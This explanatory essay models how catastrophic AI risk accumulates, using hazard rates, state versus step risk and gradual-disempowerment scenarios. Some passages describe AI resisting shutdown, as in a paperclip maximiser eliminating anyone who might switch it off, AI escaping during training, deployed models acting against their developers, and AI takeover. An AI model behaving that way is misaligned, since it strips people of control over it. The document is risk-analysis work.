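# How catastrophic risk from AI accumulates over time, and whether transformative AI bends the curve

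## How to read a risk curve

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI systems do harm on a global scale, whether through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. The most extreme outcomes are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control. People who study this risk tend to state it as a probability by some date, and their figures differ widely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports forecasts from four leading AI models, made in September 2026, of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median probability was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by the end of 2050.

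Each of these figures is one point on a risk curve, which plots the probability that a catastrophe has happened by each date. Between today and the forecast date, the curve can climb evenly, stay low and then rise sharply, or rise and level off. Much of the argument is about whether the curve bends when AI becomes powerful enough to remake the economy. To follow that argument, a reader needs to know which event and which milestone a source uses, and a little arithmetic.

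### The milestone and the event

The grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, calls the milestone transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. It also gives a more detailed test, which an AI can pass in any of several ways. The AI could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human labour. Or the AI technology could drive the transition itself, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might. Such a system need not match people at everything, since great strength in a few sciences might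 be enough.

Readers often take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the original industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death and of both world wars.

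If transformative AI is defined by its effects, observers may be able to date its arrival only years later, so modellers often use milestones of ability instead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends at an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates that this takeoff period would last 1.5 years if the developer divided its computing power as usual and faced no regulation. The economist Gan (2026) builds a simulation on those milestones in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The Automated Coder and an economic transformation could arrive years apart, so any claim that the risk curve bends at "the arrival" needs to specify which event is meant.

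The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. Gan uses it for an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses it for an event that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, includes outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing an outcome that severe within five years.

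A risk estimate depends heavily on how severe an event must be to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The same panel's figure for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people by 2050 was 2 percent. The two figures differ about thirtyfold because they measure different events, so plotting them on one chart would make them look like conflicting estimates of the same risk.

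### From hazard to probability

The arithmetic comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, which is the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment if it has not happened yet. For AI catastrophe, people quote this rate per month or per year. The hazard curve plots it over time.

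Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, which is the area under the hazard curve. The probability of catastrophe in that period is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. The exponential appears because survival is a chain of successes. Cut the period into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 minus a small hazard, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those factors. As the slices shrink, the product approaches e^(−H).

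In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to an H of 0.12, and P, the probability of catastrophe within the year, is about 11 percent. H and P are nearly equal when small, which is why people mix them up, but they diverge as they grow. A probability of 75 percent, the figure his simulation uses for a takeoff at full speed, corresponds to an H of 1.39. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) suggests reading H as the number of events to expect if the event could repeat, which is why it can exceed 1. Halving the hazard rate throughout that takeoff would halve H to 0.69 but lower the probability only to 50 percent.

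In a longer example with invented numbers, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for 5 years, then 3 percent a year for 10 years, then 0.2 percent a year for 20 years.

- The opening stretch contributes 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 to H, and the probability by its end is about 0.5 percent.
- The dangerous decade contributes 10 × 0.03 = 0.30. H is now 0.305 and the probability about 26 percent.
- The calmer twenty years contribute 20 × 0.002 = 0.04. H reaches 0.345 and the probability about 29 percent.

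Adding the yearly percentages gives 34.5%, which is too high because each percentage applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. In the last stretch, for instance, 4 percentage points of hazard add only 3 points of probability, because in about a quarter of cases the catastrophe has happened before the stretch begins.

### Same total, different shapes

Hazard curves take many forms. In Clark and colleagues' medical examples, the hazard is constant for healthy people, rises for leukaemia patients, falls for patients recovering from surgery, and rises then falls for tuberculosis patients. The hazard of dying from any cause grows roughly exponentially over much of adult life. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz reported this pattern in 1825, and *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) reviews it.

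For AI, four shapes matter most. The figures below adjust the hazard in each so that all four reach the same probability after 35 years. The humped case is the worked example above.

| Shape | Hazard rate | Risk by year 5 | Risk by year 15 | Risk by year 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.99 percent a year throughout | 4.8% | 13.7% | 29.2% |
| Rising | 0.1 percent a year at first, doubling every 6.7 years | 0.7% | 3.5% | 29.2% |
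| Humped | 0.1, then 3, then 0.2 percent a year | 0.5% | 26.3% | 29.2% |
| Single jump | Zero except for one moment in year 10 | 0% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

On a chart of the hazard rate, a constant hazard is a flat line, a rising hazard sweeps upward, a hump is a plateau with low ground on both sides, and a jump is a spike. The risk curves are less distinct. With a constant hazard, the curve climbs with a gentle bend. With a rising hazard, it stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. With a hump, it runs nearly flat, climbs for a decade and nearly levels off. A jump produces a vertical step, which fits a danger that comes all at once, such as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact". Which shape applies depends partly on whether danger accrues with the time spent at a level of technology (state risk) or with each advance to a new one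 (step risk).

A forecast for a single date doesn't show which of these shapes the curve has. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent in a decade is equally consistent with a steady hazard of a little over 1 percent a year and with nine years of almost no risk followed by one year that carries nearly all of it.

### Where the curve bends

A risk curve bends even when the danger stays the same from year to year, because a probability cannot pass 100 percent. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the probability rises by 1 percentage point in the first year. After a century it stands at 63 percent and rises by only 0.37 points a year, although the danger to a world that is still intact has not changed. Calling AI risk "non-linear" is therefore informative only if it means that the hazard rate itself changes. A simple check is to convert each probability to cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1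 − P), and plot H against time. The plot is a straight line if the hazard is constant, so a bend in it reflects a real change in danger.

The term "inflection point" needs the same care. In mathematics it is the date at which the risk curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. To find it, write h for the hazard rate and S for the probability of having survived so far. The slope of the risk curve is h × S, a general identity of survival analysis that also appears in *A unified survival-analysis approach to insect population development and survival times*. Over time h changes at some rate h′, while S shrinks at the rate h × S. The slope of the risk curve therefore changes at the rate

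h′S − h²S = S(h′ − h²)

and the risk curve steepens for as long as h′ is greater than h²: the hazard rate must be growing faster than its own square. When the hazard is small this is easy. At 1 percent a year, a rise of more than 0.01 percentage points a year is enough. At 50 percent a year the hazard would have to climb by more than 25 points a year. A constant hazard never meets the condition, so its risk curve flattens from the first day. A smooth hump stops meeting it slightly before the hazard peaks.

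If the hazard rate grows exponentially at a rate g from a low starting value h₀, then h′ = gh, and the condition reduces to h < g. The inflection comes when h reaches g. The cumulative hazard is then (h − h₀)/g = 1 − h₀/g, which is very nearly 1, so the probability of catastrophe is close to 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. This holds whether the hazard doubles every year or every decade, provided it starts low enough.

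Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles annually. The probability of catastrophe is about 1 percent after three years and 9 percent after six. It reaches 63 percent after 9.4 years, which is when the risk curve stops steepening. On a chart, the curve would seem to bend years earlier. If the arrival of transformative AI starts this growth, that arrival marks the start of the bend, and the strict inflection point comes later, when catastrophe is already more likely than not. The two dates coincide only if the hazard jumps suddenly and then stays flat or falls, as in the three-stretch example, where the slope rises from 0.1 to 3 points a year at year 5 and declines from then on. Most people who speak of an inflection point in AI risk loosely mean the date when the hazard rate starts to change sharply.

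Even that date can come after the milestone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a simulation study with the same 75 percent total, puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last 3 months of a full-speed takeoff. By the formula above, the probability rises from about 29 percent to 75 percent over those months.

### Two questions about the hazard

The shape of the risk curve comes down to whether the hazard rate changes sharply when transformative AI arrives, and whether it falls afterwards.

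A smooth risk forecast is weak evidence that risk won't jump when transformative AI arrives. A forecaster might be sure that one risky moment is coming, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, but think it equally likely to fall in any of the next 30 years. Her cumulative risk curve would be a straight line rising 1 percentage point a year, because her uncertainty about the date spreads out the jump. It therefore helps to ask for the hazard by time before or after the arrival, as well as by calendar year.

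How the curve ends depends on whether the hazard falls afterwards. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the cumulative hazard over the whole future is finite. In the three-stretch example, if the hazard stayed at 0.2 percent a year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would pass 50 percent about two centuries into the calm. If the hazard instead halved every 20 years from the start of the calm, that probability would never exceed 31 percent. The hypothesis that danger is high for a limited time and then very low is called the "time of perils".

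Some models assume how much hazard remains after the takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts hazard only during the takeoff period, on the view that an AI that outclasses top experts and is still under control could help make its successors pursue the goals people intend. Its 75 percent risk figure therefore covers only the takeoff. A further hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years afterward would raise the total to 85 percent.

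A pooled curve can also fall when none of the forecasters expects the risk to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which is about how AI systems fail on longer and longer tasks, explains why, as demographers have long known, the average of several constant hazards of different sizes seems to decline over time. Suppose half of a panel believes the hazard is a constant 4 percent a year and the other half believes it is a constant 0.1 percent. The pooled hazard starts at about 2 percent a year and drops to 0.6 percent after 50 years without a catastrophe, because surviving that long is much more likely if the low figure was right all along.

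## Danger from having a technology and danger from advancing it

The hazard rate can jump when AI advances, either because the world now contains a more dangerous technology or because the advance itself is dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind of danger a state risk and the second a step risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and it ends when the move is complete.

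Asteroids are the usual example of a state risk. Unless someone can deflect it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. People create state risks too. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites nuclear war, whose probability also builds up year after year. Bostrom's example of a step risk is a minefield, because running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* calls step risk "transition risk", as *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes.

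AI can pose both kinds of danger at once. In Gan's account, a deployed model is a state hazard because it can act against its developers' intentions, and each further month of use gives it more chances to do so. Training a stronger model is a step hazard because it creates a system whose properties nobody yet knows.

### Counting the danger by capability

To see how speed affects each kind, it helps to add up the hazard by level of capability instead of by month. Let F stand for the capability of the best AI and v for the speed at which F rises. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at that level, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Before any protection from safety research, the hazard rate in a given month is

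h(F) + k(F) × v

Now take a small advance in capability, ΔF. At speed v it lasts ΔF/v months. Multiplying the hazard rate by that duration gives the hazard of the advance:

h(F) × ΔF/v + k(F) × ΔF

In the second term the speed has cancelled out. A developer that moves twice as fast runs twice the step hazard per month for half as many months. Adding up all the small advances from the start of the period to the end gives the cumulative hazard:

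H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first integral is the state risk, which shrinks as v grows, and the second is the step risk, which does not depend on v.

This illustration uses two figures from Gan: a cumulative hazard of 1.39 for a full-speed takeoff, and an equal split between state risk and step risk. It assumes that nobody learns anything about safety during the takeoff.

| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Total H | Probability of catastrophe |
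|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 87.5% |
| Full | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 75% |
| Double | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 65% |
| Instantaneous | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |

On these assumptions, moving faster is safer, but no speed brings the probability below 50 percent. The usual case for slowing down therefore depends on a possibility the identity leaves out, that people might use the extra time to make later systems safer.

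A pause sets v to zero, which stops the step hazard but not the state hazard, so the risk that builds up during a pause depends on when it happens. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the Automated Coder adds about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard. With no safety knowledge, a one-month pause at the most capable model would add 2.82, equivalent to a 94 percent chance of catastrophe.

### How speed alone can bend the curve

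The speed of progress affects when the step risk occurs, but not its total. Gan's full-speed path covers the upper half of its capability range in the last 3 of its 18 months. If every unit of capability gained were equally dangerous, half of the step hazard would fall in those 3 months, at five times the average monthly rate of the first 15. With a constant state hazard, only a sixth of the total would fall in those months. So the risk curve can bend sharply upward near the end of a takeoff just because progress is accelerating. If stronger models are also more dangerous to build, as Gan assumes, the bend is even sharper.

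For state risk, faster progress can raise the hazard rate in the short term while lowering the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this using the same change of variables, with a general level of technology in place of AI capability. Consider the previous section's example of 5 quiet years, 10 dangerous ones and 20 calmer ones. Suppose the danger is all state risk and the world passes through the first two stretches twice as fast. By year 5, the probability of catastrophe is 7.5 percent instead of 0.5 percent, which makes the acceleration look harmful. But the faster world leaves the dangerous stretch after seven and a half years. The two risk curves cross soon after year 10, and by year 35 the probability of catastrophe is 19 percent on the faster path and 29 percent on the slower one.

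This result holds under two conditions. First, the danger must eventually fall away, because otherwise a temporary acceleration makes no difference in the end. Second, the hazard must depend on the technology rather than on the date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a case in which protective policy improves at a fixed pace, so faster technological progress can outpace it and raise the total risk.

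They also question whether a step is equally dangerous at every speed. In their more general version, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed, v, raised to the power ζ (zeta). Adding up the hazard by level of technology instead of over time divides it by v, so the cumulative hazard is proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, which is the pure step risk of the identity above. If ζ is 0, the formula describes a pure state risk. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous side by side than one after another, perhaps because nobody can use what one experiment teaches to make the next safer. If ζ is 2, for example, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard.

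When ζ is above 1, going too fast and going too slowly are both dangerous. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that at normal speed the state hazard adds up to 0.60 and the step hazard to 0.15, for a total of 0.75. Doubling the speed lowers the total to 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. Doubling it again brings the total back to 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75. Halving the normal speed raises it to 1.20 + 0.075 = 1.275. The safest speed in this example is twice the normal one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), state the general result that such a trade-off can make the safest speed finite, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

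According to the same passage, a world that stagnates permanently avoids the risk of the steps it never takes. Changing the speed of progress leaves step risk unchanged only when the starting and ending levels of technology are fixed. But a world that stops advancing stays at one level of technology indefinitely, and if that level carries any constant hazard, catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

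### Barriers and routes

So far h and k could have any shape. How abruptly they rise with capability depends on how many things must go wrong together.

McAleese gives the example of an AI that tries to invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology. It might have to understand scientific papers, make plans, carry out and interpret experiments, and model how other actors, such as humans, will behave. If it failed at any one of these, the project could fail. In 2022 he judged that AI systems at the time, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, were not a major source of existential risk because they lacked one or more of the abilities needed to transform the world.

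In a chain like this, the probabilities multiply. If a catastrophe requires five independent barriers to fall, and each falls with probability p, the chance that all five fall is p⁵. If instead any one of five independent routes is enough, and each is open with probability p, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

| Chance that each barrier is down, or each route open | All five barriers down | At least one of five routes open |
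|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 99.999% |

As p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, each barrier gets much weaker, but the chain still almost always holds. The overall risk then grows nineteenfold as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Someone watching only the overall risk would see very little change until p reached 0.5 and might well conclude that the barriers were sound.

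The difference also affects the shape of the risk curve. If each of five barriers has a 10 percent hazard per year of falling permanently, each has a 50 percent chance of being down after about 7 years and a 90 percent chance after about 23. Catastrophe requires all five to be down, so its probability is 3 percent after 7 years and 59 percent after 23, and the curve is steepest after 16 years. If there are instead five separate routes to catastrophe, each with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the hazards add up to a constant 5 percent a year. The probability of catastrophe is then 30 percent after 7 years and 68 percent after 23, and the curve never steepens.

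The risk depends heavily on whether the five barriers fail independently. If a single cause, such as a flaw in software that every safeguard runs on, makes them all fail together, they protect no better than one barrier. The risk is then 50 percent instead of 3 percent when p is 0.5, and 90 percent instead of 59 percent when p is 0.9, which is a much smaller proportional difference. Shared causes therefore raise the early part of the curve most and make the later climb less abrupt.

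Which arrangement fits AI depends partly on the event. AI could contribute to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in many ways, so the probability of such an event should build up fairly smoothly. An event that kills a tenth of humanity has to get past far more obstacles, including people's efforts to stop it, so a late and steep rise is more plausible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the pathways through which several AI risks could lead to harm. Such maps can show where two pathways pass through the same barrier, in which case the simple formulas no longer apply.

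### When nobody knows the date

As the previous section showed, uncertainty about when a sudden jump in risk will come can make the forecast rise in a straight line. Suppose one future step in AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, there is no other danger, and the step is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years. The forecast of cumulative risk rises by 1 percentage point a year. But whenever the step comes, the risk is zero before it, jumps to 20 percent at once, and doesn't rise again.

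If the step is the same size whenever it comes, the forecast risk curve is the arrival curve multiplied by a constant. Its shape reflects beliefs about when the step will come and doesn't show how suddenly the danger comes. A forecaster who expects the step around year 10, give or take a few years, will draw an S-shaped curve that is steepest at year 10. She could draw the same curve if she expected a state risk to rise and then fall over those years.

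Later forecasts can help tell these cases apart. If ten years pass and the step hasn't come, the same 20 percent risk is spread over the remaining ten years, so the risk for the coming year doubles to 2 percent. It is 4 percent after 15 years and 20 percent with one year left. A forecaster who believed in a constant state hazard of 1 percent a year would still say 1 percent at each of those dates.

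Some people who study existential risk object to stating it per century, because an uncertain date hides the jump in risk. Suppose a step carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and nobody has any idea when it will come. One way to handle such ignorance is Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of a first occurrence falls slowly as periods pass without one. If one century has already passed without the step, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance that it comes in the next, and so a 13 percent risk of catastrophe. If nine more centuries pass without it, the risk for the following century is 3.3 percent. The danger lasts only a moment, and a civilisation that gets through it is safe, but a list of these figures makes the danger seem to last a thousand years. Risk per transition describes this world better than risk per century.

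Critics reply that calling something a transition doesn't show that the danger will end. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, and it left a lasting danger that rises and falls with relations between the countries that have them. AI might do the same, even if people eventually manage it fairly well. A lasting risk of just 1 percent a century would add up to an even chance of catastrophe in about 70 centuries. The objection to per-century figures is right that they make a single jump look like a long slope. But the example assumed that risk would be low after the jump, and for AI that assumption needs its own argument.

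### Is AI danger a step or a state?

*State vs. step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. It also infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states, because step risks tend to be man-made and man-made risks are by far the larger share. That inference is weak, since nuclear war is man-made but mainly a state risk.

McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, as a pure step. Cumulative risk jumps when someone creates it and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI can prevent all further ones. The risk levels off because he defines an aligned superintelligence, one with the goals its makers intended, as harmless and powerful enough to remove every other danger. The same conclusion would not follow for a weaker system or for a world with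 several rival systems.

He uses the classification to ask whether delay is safer. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about 1 percentage point. He compares this reduction with the state risks that the world faces while it waits. Ord estimates all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year, so a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by ten thousand times the natural risk it adds. Only other man-made dangers could make waiting the riskier choice, and they would have to add about 1 percent a year. The conclusion depends on his guess that preparation reduces the step risk, because otherwise there would be no reason to wait.

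Bostrom was more cautious, writing that superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff is fast, because the danger might then depend little on whether the takeoff lasts twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. If it takes months or years, deployed systems have time to do harm, and state risk can make up a good part of the total risk.

At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the danger after transformative AI is entirely a state risk. The extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. If the hazard started at zero and rose by 0.1 percentage points a year, the probability of extinction would be 5 percent after 10 years and 36 percent after 30. The risk curve would steepen for about 32 years without a jump. In another version, the hazard approaches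 a ceiling and stays near it, so the danger persists at a constant level.

Gan assumes an even split, which lies between these views. The division is hard to settle partly because it depends on how finely one draws the steps. Suppose developers release a new model every month and each release carries a 0.25 percent risk. On a yearly chart, these twelve steps look the same as a state hazard of 3 percent a year. Conversely, an 18-month takeoff looks like a single step on a chart that covers a thousand years, even if half of its danger comes from time spent with dangerous systems in use.

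The distinction still holds as a claim about what would happen if the pace changed. One test is whether the total danger would increase if the same advance took twice as long, with no more safety work done. Another is whether the danger would stop if developers stopped building stronger models but left the current ones running. The answers do not depend on how finely the steps are divided, although they may differ from one danger to another. An untested model escaping during training is mostly a step risk. Criminal use of a model that anyone can download is mostly a state risk, because a halt to new training would not take the model away from criminals.

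Lesser failures may help show how much of the danger comes from advancing AI and how much from having it, since nobody can repeat a catastrophe to find out. If the danger comes mainly from advancing AI, serious incidents should cluster around the training and first use of each new model. If it comes mainly from having AI, they should continue between releases, at a rate that depends on how capable the deployed systems are and how widely people use them.

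## Gradual damage that passes a point of no return

In the formula for state and step risk, the state hazard depends only on how capable the best AI is, so the hazard would stay constant if developers stopped making AI more capable. But some kinds of harm build up over time. After twenty years of relying on AI, a hospital may have few doctors left who can work without it, even if the AI has not changed. With enough damage of this kind, the hazard rate could keep rising even if AI became no more capable, and the world could lose its ability to recover before anyone builds an AI able to seize control.

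### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, which she defines as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips and eliminates anyone who might switch it off. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up.

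She traces both routes with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The analysis starts with a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. Connections then spread the effects, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated trades. The effects may be amplified as one AI builds on another's flawed output and worsens the error, or as a feedback loop returns the disturbance to its starting point larger than before. Finally, past some threshold, a small push changes the whole system abruptly, much as glass shatters under increasing pressure.

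She examines the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, AI may most benefit people who already have the resources to adapt, which would widen inequality. In politics, governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Military uses of AI affect the balance of power and the direction of research. She covers damage to public information mainly when discussing politics and the loss of shared ways to check facts.

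When risk accumulates, many AI systems each damage a few parts of society, and the combined damage weakens the corrections that normally contain a disturbance. The point of no return therefore depends on how well society can repair itself as well as on what AI can do. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would disturb every part of society at once, and each resource it gained would make it harder to stop.

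In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets and set off riots, and distrust hinders efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

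She calls the scenario a thought experiment. The hypothesis is that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the shock in the scenario is a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario would support the hypothesis better if it showed that a society without the years of erosion would have recovered from the same attack.

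### Losing influence without a collapse

People could also lose control of their future without a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need people. Labour receives about 60 percent of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Cultures need people to carry them on, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

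If AI replaced people in the economy, the security forces and cultural production, each could function without people and would be under less pressure to serve them. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several loops that could speed this up:

- In the economy, firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the switch to AI more necessary.
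- In culture, material that AI produces ends up in the training data of later AI. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users spread its conversations online, and a few lines of prompting can now draw similar behaviour from other companies' models.
- In the state, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need of its citizens' consent. AI surveillance also helps it to stop protests that might restore their influence.
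- Between the economy and the state, companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying for rules that allow more automation.

Using one system to correct another can shift the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on the government, which no longer depends on them. The early signs may also be encouraging. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified trajectory, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

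Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which humans permanently lose influence, and think it could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. This loss could lead to extinction, but might at first coincide with rapid growth.

### A model of spread and repair

A small model with invented numbers can show how steady pressure ends in sudden change. Let D be the amount of damage in a society. New damage arrives at a rate of u units a month, existing damage spreads at rate f, and people repair it at rate r. The monthly change in damage is then

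u + fD − rD

If f is below r, damage settles where this change is zero, at

D = u/(r − f)

With u = 1 and r = 0.5, the damage settles at 5 when the spread rate, f, is 0.3 and at 20 when f is 0.45. Once f reaches 0.5, the damage grows without limit, even though the outside pressure, u, is the same in every case. The spread rate might rise because many firms have connected their AI systems to one another, so no single system needs to trigger the runaway growth.

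This version has a threshold but no point of no return. However high the damage climbs, it subsides if people bring f back well below r. Irreversibility requires a further assumption, which is that damage weakens repair. Suppose the repair rate falls by 0.005 for each unit of damage, so that it is 0.5 in an undamaged society and zero at 100 units. The condition for damage to stay constant becomes

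u − (r − f)D + 0.005D² = 0

This equation has two solutions when f is low enough. The lower one is a resting level that damage returns to after a small shock, and the higher one is a tipping point beyond which damage keeps growing.

| Spread rate f | Resting level with constant repair | Resting level with weakening repair | Tipping point | Shock needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 5.9 | 34.1 | 28.3 |
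| 0.35 | 6.7 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.36 | 7.1 | None | None | No shock needed |

As f rises from 0.30 to 0.35, everyday damage less than doubles, but the smallest shock that would cause a collapse shrinks by almost two thirds. A modest shock could then destroy a society that would once have survived it. If shocks become four times rarer with each doubling in size, the hazard rate of collapse rises eightfold.

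At f = 0.36, the resting level disappears. Damage that starts at 10 units takes nearly 20 years to reach 20, then only two and a half more years to reach 100. For most of that time, society would look almost stable. It recovers only if people cut f back to 0.30 before the damage passes 34.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a similar structure in a formal model of how AI assistance affects people's capacity to adapt. In the model, this capacity has a stable high level and a stable low level, with an unstable threshold between them. A society that falls below the threshold drifts to the low level, even though the high level still exists.

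### Would people repair the damage?

Damage might instead prompt people to repair more, which would reverse the result. If the repair rate rises by 0.005 for each unit of damage, damage always levels off. Even at a spread rate of 0.6, which would cause runaway growth with a constant repair rate, it levels off at about 27. Much of the dispute over gradual catastrophe is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

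Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out social resistance. In their accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

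Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make resistance ineffective. Until a state has such forces, protests and strikes should work about as well as they do now, so the argument is stronger for late stages than for early ones.

Resistance might not make the future smoother, however. Jedlička expects sudden breaks and coins the term "social singularity" for a point at which people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. Such a reaction might stop dangerous AI or lead to violent conflict.

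*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical online post, makes a different case for optimism. Its author thinks that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. Wages may vanish, but people would still own the capital and receive the income from it. The leaders of states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep their power, and could keep it unless their AIs were misaligned. The remaining dangers would then be misaligned AI and a few people holding extreme power. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either.

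A reply below the post, apparently by Kulveit, objects that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that a formal owner may have little say. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but he no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter answers that taking power from English kings required a rebellion and the execution of Charles I. The history supports both points, since formal titles can outlast real power and the people who hold power usually fight to keep it.

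In a separate post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics expect the state to fix the economy and democratic culture to fix the state, although all three weaken for the same reason. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the safeguards fail independently. It doesn't show that they will all fail, because people might act to protect several at once. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an EA Forum post, questions whether society today serves people well enough for its corrective feedback to work. If it doesn't, the repair rate is already lower than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

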